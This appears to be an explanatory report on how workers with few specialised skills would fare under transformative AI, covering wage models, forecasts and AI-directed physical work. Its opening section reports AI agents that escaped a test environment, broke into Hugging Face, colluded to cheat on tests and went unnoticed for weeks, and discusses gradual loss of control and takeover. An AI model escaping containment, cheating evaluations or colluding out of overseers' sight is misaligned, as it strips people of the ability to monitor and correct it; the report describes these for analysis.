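# How people with few specialised skills would fare under transformative AI and rapid loss of human control

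## What the question covers and what an ordinary person's living depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That revolution took several generations to move most British workers off the land and into towns and factories. Some researchers expect AI to bring a change of that size within a few years, and some of them also fear that people will lose control of the AI systems involved. People with ordinary jobs and little property would then have to worry about both their income and their survival. Economists have mostly written about income, and AI safety researchers mostly about survival.

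### The main terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the work humans can do. A firm could use such a system to settle insurance claims and, through a robot body, to lay bricks. Many authors use a weaker definition that covers only cognitive work, the kind done at a desk, so a system could meet it without being able to do a bricklayer's job.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, sets out the arithmetic. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does roughly ten times as much work of a given quality as it did a year before. Multiplied together, that is 25-fold growth a year in the research effort of AI systems, while human research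 effort grows by less than 5%. Suppose the two were equal one January. By the next January, if the trends held, AI would be doing about 96% of the world's research. The essay's conclusion is that a century of technological progress could then fit into less than ten years. (If machines could also build more machines with little human labour, physical production might take off too, in an industrial explosion.)

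People and institutions would not speed up to match the pace of technical change. The essay imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster, which leaves President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. At that speed, a worker on a two-year retraining course would go through as much technical change as twenty years brought at the old pace.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. A limited case came to light in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards off. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They got out of a test environment that OpenAI had thought was well isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform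 where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for information that would help with the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests, citing an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. No person had told them to cooperate. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the agents' wider activity had gone on for two months before anyone realised. OpenAI reported no harm to its customers'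 data or services, and hardly anyone outside the two companies would have noticed any effect.

People disagree about how much to read into this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI to raise money, because investors hear them as stories about powerful models. The agents held no territory and ran no power stations, so "halfway" seems to overstate their power. It is more plausible as a description of how far people had lost the ability to see what was going on, because the investigators had to use one of the models involved in the hacking to read the records, and they were not confident that they would have caught it lying.

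An AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions hold effectively all power. The systems would control armies, banks and electricity grids, and people could not change how these were run through elections, strikes or court orders. Large numbers of people might still be alive. How many would die is a separate question, with its own estimates.

### Two people

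In this report, people with few specialised skills are those whose work many others could do after short training. The phrase describes only their position in the labour market, so it includes a man who speaks four languages but stacks shelves for a living.

Two invented people serve as examples of workers with few specialised skills. Joan is 46 and works as a clerk for an insurer in a city of three million. She enters claims, checks forms and answers customers' emails, and a new colleague learns the job in about six weeks. She rents a flat on the ninth floor and has two months' pay in the bank and a small workplace pension. Pavel is 35 and lives in a town of 5,000. From spring to autumn he picks fruit and mends fences on farms, and in winter he digs, carries and mixes concrete on building sites. A healthy adult can learn most of this work in days. He has almost no savings, but he owns the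 small house his mother left him, which has a wood stove and a vegetable plot.

Joan does all her work on a computer, so software alone could in principle do it. Pavel's work needs a body that can cross a muddy field. AI would therefore affect them in different ways and probably at different times, even though an economist in 2019 might have classed both as "low-skilled".

The group can also grow. A translator's or junior programmer's skill is scarce only until machines can do the same work. Rapid change could put many people with degrees in Joan's position, competing with her for whatever jobs remain.

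### What a household lives on

A household's income comes from three sources:

income = wages + income from property + transfers

Wages are payments for work. Property income includes interest, dividends, rent and pension payouts, as well as what a household saves by owning what it uses. Pavel owns his home, so he saves the rent he would otherwise pay, which is worth as much to him as receiving the same amount in cash. Transfers are payments people receive without selling anything in return, either from the state (unemployment benefit, a state pension, a housing allowance) or from relatives.

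Joan lives almost wholly on wages. If she lost her wage, her savings would last two months, or somewhat longer if she cut back, and then she would depend on transfers. Pavel is in the same position apart from his housing. A wage requires someone willing to pay enough for the work that the worker can live on it. Property income requires already owning something and having other people respect that ownership. Transfers require someone able and willing to pay, and a rule or family tie that includes the person in need.

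People need working supply systems as well as money. Joan's dinner depends on a card payment that clears through her bank's computers, a supermarket whose software reorders stock, and a lorry that delivers it. An electric pump brings water up to the ninth floor. Her heating needs electricity even if the boiler burns gas, and her blood-pressure tablets come through a pharmacy that reads prescriptions from a database. Pavel can heat a room with wood and live partly on potatoes for a while, but he has asthma and cannot make his own inhalers.

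Joan could therefore go hungry either because she has no money or because the shops have no food. Most of the arguments about automation concern the first possibility, and much of the worry about a loss of human control concerns the second.

### Four situations

If AI takes over most work while humans keep control of it, production grows, probably a great deal, and courts and parliaments still function. Joan's problem is then how much of that output she can claim through what she owns and what the state will pay her. But human control could mean control by only a few people. Joan might find it hard to tell a takeover by AI from a takeover by whoever controls the most capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both as dangers.

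People might instead lose control gradually. Ministries, banks and employers would hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are quicker and cheaper, and each step would look sensible. After some years, no official would understand the whole arrangement well enough to reverse it. Daily life could still go on smoothly for a long time. Joan might not notice a problem until a system turned down her benefit claim and she could find no person with the power to overrule it. People could also hand over too much of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control.

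A severe disruption that society survives would be sudden. Agents like those of July 2026, but more capable and with wider reach, might knock out electricity or payments across a country, in a failed bid for power or as a side effect of pursuing a narrower aim. People would then restore the systems over weeks or months. Joan and Pavel would need to stay alive and reasonably healthy until then, and afterwards they would want work.

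In a full takeover, nobody restores the old order. What happens to the two of them depends on how the AI systems treat people, and neither has any say in that.

The same advantage can be very useful in one of these situations and useless in another. If AI did most work under human control, a portfolio of shares would be about the best thing Joan could own, since the owners of the machines would collect the income that once went to workers. During a month without banking, she could not use it to buy bread, and after a takeover no court would enforce her ownership. Pavel's stove and vegetable plot save him a little money in normal times and could keep him fed and warm through a bad month, but they would not replace thirty years of wages. Citizenship of a rich state with generous benefits is valuable as long as the state answers to its citizens, so its value would fade as humans lost control,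 perhaps before anyone noticed.

Any such advantage is useful only while what it depends on is still in place. Shares depend on courts, savings in a bank depend on the bank's computers, and a strong worker's wage depends on employers having no cheaper machine.

### How near such changes might be

The most informative recent evidence on timing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train a model, as the cause and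 attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. It also found no convincing sign of an obstacle that would slow progress within the next twelve months, but said it might have missed some, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This evidence has limits. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the judgement largely on trust. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The acceleration may also hold only for well-specified tasks, but that is less reassuring for Joan than for a manager, because entering insurance claims is extremely well specified.

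Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it used to be. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which includes Joan's job but not Pavel's, arrives before 2028.

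Less than three months earlier, the boldest of these forecasters had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%, and his model had given a chance below 4% of so much acceleration by November 2026. After an error that large, the model may be wrong again, in either direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the update was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

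Others doubt that AI progress can sustain itself at all. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI must lead to another at least as large. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and he grants that forecasters have underestimated AI before.

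*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known sceptical account, is about what happens outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet, as normal, and they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They see a long series of bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed economy, and Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the effects to take decades.

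By July 2026, Narayanan had added a condition. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework is right unless there is some discontinuity, possibly from AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His main precedent is software. In a separate post published before METR's assessment, he pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need programmers and ship new versions only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to do the ill-defined work in between.

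METR's own material gives him some support. Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two numbers cover different periods, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, a large gain in individual productivity seems to lead to a much smaller gain in the finished product. The gain would presumably be smaller still at Joan's insurer, which has old software, a regulator and a manager who has to approve things.

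Those delays slow job losses more than they slow the loss of human control over AI. Before AI can replace Joan, her employer has to buy it, test it and reorganise an office around it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first.

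## What human work would be paid once machines can do it

Suppose Joan's insurer has bought the software, tested it and found that it can do everything she does. She could still offer to work for less, and at some wage the insurer would keep her on. Most of the disagreement among economists about AI and pay comes down to how low that wage would be and whether a person could live on it. (If the law set a minimum wage above it, the insurer would not employ her at all.)

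### The wage formula

An employer gains by hiring another worker as long as the worker adds more to output than they cost. When employers compete for workers, the wage therefore ends up equal to the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. That wage can be far below the value of the work as a whole. An insurer that processed no claims would go bankrupt, but losing one of its 42 claims clerks would barely affect it.

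Economists often describe a whole economy with this formula:

Y = A L^a K^b

Y is total output and L is the amount of labour. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, roads and tools, and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds, so if a is 0.6, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. The wage is the derivative of output with respect to labour:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b

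The exponent on L is negative because a is less than 1, so adding labour lowers the wage. Adding capital or improving technology raises it.

AI that can replace a person counts as labour here. Let a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and suppose that AI workers raise the effective amount of labour 100-fold while capital grows only 10-fold. The wage is then multiplied by 100^(−0.4) × 10^0.4, which is about 0.16 × 2.5, or 0.4. If Joan earned $2,000 a month before, she would earn about $800 in an economy that produces 40 times as much. Technology would have to improve about 2.5-fold to bring her back to $2,000.

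If capital had also grown 100-fold, her wage would not have changed. Because a + b = 1, the economy has constant returns to scale, so multiplying all the inputs by 100 also multiplies output by 100 and leaves each worker as productive as before. Adding artificial workers therefore lowers wages only if something else the workers need, such as capital, grows more slowly than their number.

### Scarce land and the cost of running a machine

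Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, suggested that over the next few decades AI workers might multiply much faster than the ordinary capital that makes them useful, such as railway tracks and factories, as in the example above. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would take an enormous amount of planning and many permits. Over a longer period, the limit would instead be land, energy and other resources that investment cannot increase.

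To see what land does, add it to the formula as a third input, W, with its own exponent c:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, wages fall to 63% of their old level if labour and capital both grow 100-fold on the same amount of land, and to 40% if both grow 10,000-fold. Wages fall even though capital keeps up with labour, because labour and capital together have decreasing returns to scale when land is fixed.

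Something similar happened for thousands of years. Populations grew while farmland did not, and wages kept sinking back to the subsistence wage, the lowest a person can live on. After the Industrial Revolution, invention outpaced population growth and wages rose. Barnett accepts that AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but he doubts that it could do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so invention must eventually slow down while land stays scarce.

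In the old farming economies, starvation put a floor under wages. When pay fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer, and pay recovered. That floor disappears if machines can do the same work, because the supply of labour no longer shrinks when people starve. Pay can then fall to the cost of running a machine, even if that is too little to buy food. A very large population of machines could also make food more expensive while lowering human wages, because data centres can take up land that would otherwise grow crops.

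Barnett guessed that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He did not derive these numbers from the formula, and he also allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer dealing with people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI with important decisions. The argument from physical limits gives little support to the 20-year figure, since Barnett thinks technology is still far from those limits. The 20-year figure therefore has to rest mainly on the argument that capital would fall behind, and machines that can build railways and power stations would weaken that argument too.

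He was writing only about wages. He is fairly optimistic about people's welfare, because they might live on investments, state support or charity.

### Paying people for the compute they save

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo reached a much milder conclusion from a similar starting point. In his model, AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough compute (computing power, plus the energy to act on the physical world). Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

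Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work is welcome, but growth can continue without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases, customer support and, with some humour, academic economics.

Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If people kept one essential job to themselves, such as maintaining power lines, the rest of the economy would grow with the supply of compute, while the number of people would limit the amount of maintenance. Maintenance would become more and more expensive until it was worth using compute to do it.

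From then on, an hour of work is worth the compute it saves:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to do the same work

Suppose that copying an hour of Joan's work takes one unit of compute, and copying an hour of Pavel's takes fifty. If a unit could earn 20 cents elsewhere, Joan's hour is worth 20 cents and Pavel's is worth $10. No employer would offer Joan more than 20 cents, since the software would be cheaper. But competing employers would bid her pay up to that amount, because each hour she works frees a unit of compute for something else. Her wage is therefore never zero, though it could be very close to zero if copying her work takes very little compute.

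How much computation a job needs matters more here than how hard people find it. Walking over rough ground with a load feels easy to a person but takes a machine a lot of computation, and the reverse is true of filling in forms. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which extends the theory, shows that if essential physical tasks need enough computation, people could go on doing them for a long time and labour would keep a real share of income. How long that might last for Pavel depends on what robots cost.

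Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, perhaps including answering Joan's customers. According to Restrepo, nobody automates such work because so many people are available to do it, at such low wages, that using compute would be a waste. Their pay is below the cost of the machine and does not rise as the economy grows.

He nevertheless concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. In the proof, a small cross-section of the workforce moves to a zone without AGI and works in the old way. With constant returns, they would produce as much as they did before AGI and so earn their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose the output they had been adding, which equals their wages under AGI. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot raise total output. Their wages under AGI must therefore add up to at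 least as much as their old wages.

Labour's share of total income still tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to about 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform less than one part in 10^26 of that total.

Pay can rise even as workers' share of national income falls. In the US, that share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated that a falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by more than it reduced workers' share. They found that a somewhat lower share would also raise average wages in eleven other rich countries. But in their theory, wages peak at a certain share and decline if the share falls further, so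 evidence from a share near 60% cannot establish what would happen at 6%. They also assume constant returns to scale, as Restrepo does.

### Why Barnett and Restrepo disagree

Their disagreement is partly about land. Restrepo's basic model has only two scarce inputs, human skill and compute. Twice as much compute always supports twice as much output, so a unit of compute keeps its value, and so does the labour that saves one. If the amount of land is fixed, each added unit of compute produces less than the one before, and the wage of anyone who competes with it falls too.

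Restrepo admits that his proof fails if land is scarce. People in the zone without AGI would need fields and electricity, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he writes, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. But not everyone owns land. Joan is a tenant, so if higher land rents replaced her wage, the money would go to her landlord.

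They also differ over whose wage they are discussing. Restrepo's proof is about the sum of all wages, and the group that moves to the zone has to be a cross-section, with farmers, doctors and electricians in the right proportions, because a hundred insurance clerks on their own could not feed themselves. The sum can rise while Joan's wage falls to 20 cents an hour, if wages rise enough for people whose work takes more compute.

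Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, doubted even the claim about the average. Restrepo's proof compares a world of AGI with an economy that has no computing. Today's workers already benefit from computers, so AGI could leave them worse off than they are now, even if they would be better off than without any computing. Thompson and colleagues also pointed out that rare earth minerals might limit growth however capable AI becomes, and that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. In Joan's job that part is probably noticing when a claim looks odd, and almost anyone could do the rest.

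They also object that if the owners of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, workers might not be paid even their marginal product, because nothing would oblige the owners to keep labour markets competitive.

Thompson and colleagues are less pessimistic for workers about timing. They cited an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades at many visual tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That may well hold for checking loaves in a small bakery, but it is less reassuring for Joan. What a unit of compute can do has recently grown tenfold a year, which cuts the cost of her kind of work much faster than halving it each year would.

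Restrepo describes the transition as rougher than the end state. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by knowing how to automate each task, wages move in jumps, and a worker's pay drops at once to the cost of the compute when someone automates the last task that worker can do. Joan's work needs so little compute that her pay seems likely to fall suddenly.

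### The race between automation and investment

Workers may not be safe even if some tasks remain that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024) show why in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs for each. A frontier moves up the ranking over time. Either people or machines can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. Production needs every task, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another.

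In a simple example, there are 100 tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do as much work as 1,000 people. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those tasks gets machinery worth 20 workers, and each of the other 50 gets two people. The shortage of workers in those other tasks limits production, so human work is valuable. When machines can do 80 tasks, each of those gets machinery worth 12.5 workers, and each of the other 20 gets five people. At about 91 tasks, both figures are about 11. People are then as plentiful in their tasks as machines are in theirs, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine with the same output. The nine tasks that no machine can do don't protect anyone's pay, because all 100 workers have crowded into them.

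In one case Korinek and Suh calculated with this ratio of machines to people, wages rise steeply at first because machines take over more and more tasks from scarce workers. Wages start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and have dropped by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. The size of the fall depends on assumptions, including that a unit of machinery does the same amount of any automated task as a unit of labour. The early rise and late fall are more dependable, so several years of good wages would be poor evidence that wages were safe.

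In the model, automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while investment in new capital makes workers scarce again. If the machines could do the work of 2,000 people, the crossing point would move from 91 tasks to about 95. If automation reaches every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it does so within five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also modelled a sudden burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapsed there too, and began to recover only around the ninth year, after investment had caught up and long after a worker with two months' pay in the bank would have used up those savings.

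*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar race near full automation. Labour income can survive even as the number of tasks left to humans shrinks towards zero, if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining workers productive enough.

Scarce resources make it much harder for wages to keep rising. In Korinek and Suh's most familiar scenario, automation continues at its historical pace and wages rise forever. When they added a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25. This supports Barnett, since the result requires neither AGI nor unusually fast progress. They found the opposite when machines also automate research, because technology then improves so fast that wages soar along with output. They did not combine the two effects in one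 model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

Wages fall at different times for different workers. In a version of the model with workers of different abilities, people earn only what a machine would earn once machines can do even their hardest task. People who can still do tasks that machines can't earn more because they are scarce, but their number keeps shrinking. Joan would be among the first to lose that advantage. According to the model, slowing automation could keep wages growing, although society would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had.

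### The argument from comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) argued that people could keep good jobs even when AI is better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor does $200 worth of doctoring. Using the compute for doctoring would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the compute should do the engineering and the human should see the patients, even though the compute would be five times as productive at doctoring.

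The logic is sound and explains why Joan would find something to do, but it does not settle what she would earn. Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either processing 1,000 claims or doing the farming and baking for 100 loaves of bread. The system's owner gives up a tenth of a loaf for each claim it processes, so the owner will pay Joan up to that much per claim. If she processes ten claims an hour, she can earn up to one loaf an hour. Now suppose the system improves to 100,000 claims an hour but gets no better at making bread. Joan still has a comparative advantage in claims, and both sides still gain from the trade, but the owner will now pay at most a thousandth of a loaf per claim, so she has to work at least 100 hours for a loaf.

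If the system had become 100 times better at baking too, she would still earn a loaf an hour. Her living standard depends on whether machines improve faster at her job than at making the things she needs. They probably will, because software can process claims, while making bread also requires land.

Charles Dillon makes the same objection in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, arguing that comparative advantage determines who does which tasks but doesn't guarantee that anyone can eat. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, yet Europe has about 90% fewer of them than in 1890. Smith, who had also discussed horses, thinks they lost out because they competed with motor vehicles for city land and people's time, and that AI could do the same to humans by bidding up the price of energy.

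Smith's defence therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Chips might be such a limit, since chip factories are extremely expensive and people don't need chips to work. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed this condition and called for legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may take. With this condition, his position is fairly close to Barnett's, though he is more confident that governments would step in before people starved.

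Critics have also attacked the principle's assumptions. Textbook examples have a fixed number of workers on each side, and *What about the horses* includes the reply that AI breaks this assumption, because anyone with the hardware can make more AI workers. Restrepo adds from trade theory that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce some of everything, in which case its own costs set the prices. The AI economy would be the large country, so its computing costs would set what people were paid for their work.

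Smith argues that even if AI is abundant, a richer world will find better uses for compute, so its price will hold up, and so will the wages of people whose work saves it. The history of computing is evidence against this. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one can read Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, as the value of a computation halving every 18 months. Anyone paid for saving a fixed number of computations would have seen their pay halve just as often. Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, nevertheless cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier. But in Restrepo's formula, Joan's pay is the rental price of a chip times the chip time needed to do her job. Her pay can fall while rents rise if better software cuts that time fast enough, and lately software has been improving much faster than rents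 have been rising. Restrepo assumes that this improvement eventually stops, but nobody knows how much chip time clerical work would still need when it does.

An employer may also ignore comparative advantage within a single job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) looks at work done in a sequence of steps. Suppose AI reads a claim form, Joan judges whether the claim looks odd, and AI writes the letter. Someone then has to check the AI's output twice, once before it reaches Joan and once after the letter is written. If AI does all three steps, one check at the end may be enough. The insurer can therefore save money by giving Joan's step to AI even though she does it better for the price, however large her advantage is.

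### Work that people want from a human

These arguments leave out work that customers value because a person does it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more for a human-made print than for an AI-made one. When they heard there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI-made print did not change. Imas thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist, and that similar feelings could preserve jobs such as a doctor's, where a patient wants to hear the diagnosis from a person even if machines did everything else.

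He also says there is hardly any data on how much people would pay for this, or for which jobs. Trammell expects it to remain a small part of the economy. He suggested that someone in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would spend all their money on singers once horses and yurts became cheap, but people found other things to buy.

But a small part of a huge economy could still support a person. Smith imagines a society producing $10 million per person, in which people readily pay $300 for a haircut. Workers with few specialised skills would face many competitors for such jobs. Few of Joan's customers would pay extra for an email from a human. She might do better in a café or a care home, where her presence is part of the service, but much of that work requires only short training, and displaced clerks from other offices would apply too.

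A talent for making a team work well might be worth more. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine people and AI, a worker with the same abilities as the AI saves the firm the cost of one machine. A worker who is worse than the AI at every task can earn more than this by coordinating the rest of the team. In one simulation, very productive people who were poor at coordination lost their jobs as AI improved. Less productive workers who coordinated well moved from human teams to AI teams and kept their jobs, but wages fell for both groups.

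## How long physical work would stay in demand

Pavel can earn a living on farms and building sites as long as machines that do the same work cost more than he does or are in short supply. In late 2026 robots are common in factories, large warehouses and the taxi fleets of some American cities, but not in muddy fields. Software can already do much of Joan's job. If AI took over office work several years before manual work, people with ordinary physical abilities could for a time be in more demand than people with long professional training.

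### Why AI reached the office first

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) why AI would automate office work before physical work. Office work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and sometimes screen recordings, which developers can use to train models. Data on physical tasks, such as picking a plum by hand, costs money to record. Office work also happens inside a computer, so AI can do it without having to grip slippery objects or reach for distant ones.

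The AI software that can do office work is also improving faster than robots. Davidson and Hadshar reckon that robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency, far longer than AI software has needed lately. A company that has trained a capable model can also run millions of copies of it straight away, while a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions.

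Translators and tax advisers may therefore lose the value of their long training while Pavel still has work mixing concrete. The advantage goes to people who can lift, climb, kneel and stand all day, and many people with few specialised skills can't. Joan, at 46, could probably manage a warehouse job. Pavel's asthma might keep him off the dustier building sites.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin with people doing physical work on instructions from AI. Robot factories that can build more robot factories would follow, and eventually machines that manufacture things at a very small scale.

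### Working on instructions from AI

When the heating pump fails in a block of flats, the landlord would normally call a heating engineer. Pavel could go instead, with an AI system directing him through a phone strapped to his chest. The system would identify the pump from the camera picture, ask him to read out two gauges, work out that a valve had stuck, and tell him which way to turn the spanner and when to stop. If the pump still sounded wrong through the microphone, the system would give him another instruction. Pavel would do the physical work, with the system's instructions replacing most of what the engineer spent years learning.

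Training would lose value unevenly. An AI system could use an earpiece to explain the regulations, help find a fault and plan the job, but practised movement is harder to pass on. Somebody can explain plastering in ten minutes, but learning to leave a smooth wall takes months of practice. A heating engineer's knowledge would therefore lose more of its value than a plasterer's manual skill. In many places, the law also allows only a licensed electrician to rewire a house, however good the AI's instructions to an unlicensed worker are.

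Davidson and Hadshar guess that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three estimates. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so better instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it. And if office workers moved into manual jobs, the number of manual workers might double. The product is 12, which they round to ten.

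They call their work a rough research note, and the tenfold figure is probably too high.

Better organisation probably can't triple output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a different measure, output from a given amount of all inputs, by which the gap between factories is much smaller. A factory near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than the average one, and only about a third of such gaps comes from management and other things that AI could copy. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require as many desk workers to switch as there are manual workers now. That is conceivable in a rich country, though many of those people would rather live on savings or benefits, and it is impossible in a country where most people already do manual work on farms.

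Even a large rise in output need not raise pay. Suppose 100 fitters in a city each install one kitchen a week, and customers pay $1,000 for the labour, so each fitter earns $1,000 a week. Direction from AI then doubles the number of kitchens each fitter can install, and 100 former office workers take up the trade. The 200 fitters can now install 400 kitchens a week. If households still spend $100,000 a week on fitting, the price falls to $250 a kitchen, and each fitter earns $500 a week for installing two. Fitters would earn more than before only if the price stayed above $500, which would require a great many people in the city to be waiting for a kitchen.

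In this example, Joan would be one of the newcomers who push down the pay of workers like Pavel. His experience would protect him less than it does now, because the phone gives a newcomer much of the same knowledge.

Warehouses give some idea of what it is like to work at a machine's pace. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) describes an April 2025 study of Amazon's warehouses. Severe injuries were 40% less common in the robotic warehouses than in older ones, but milder injuries from physical strain were 77% more common. Brian Greenwood, one of the researchers, attributed the strains and sprains to the pressure of keeping up with the robots.

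### AI agents that hire people

A small market for AI-directed labour already exists. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks that need a human body, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop sign. A person does the task, sends in proof and gets paid.

Workers signed up for RentAHuman much faster than employers did. Early on, more than 160,000 people had joined and 81 AI agents were posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. By December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. A reporter who tried it for two days earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests.

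The best evidence on the jobs comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026). YeckehZaare collected the listings that searches of the site returned on 31 May and had people read each one. Of 779 genuine tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Only 48.5% of the tasks involved doing anything in the physical world. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

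The labels are unverified, and an agent's owner may well post under their own name. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder says that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. The jobs are odd. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, but the client was an artist trying out the site. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes.

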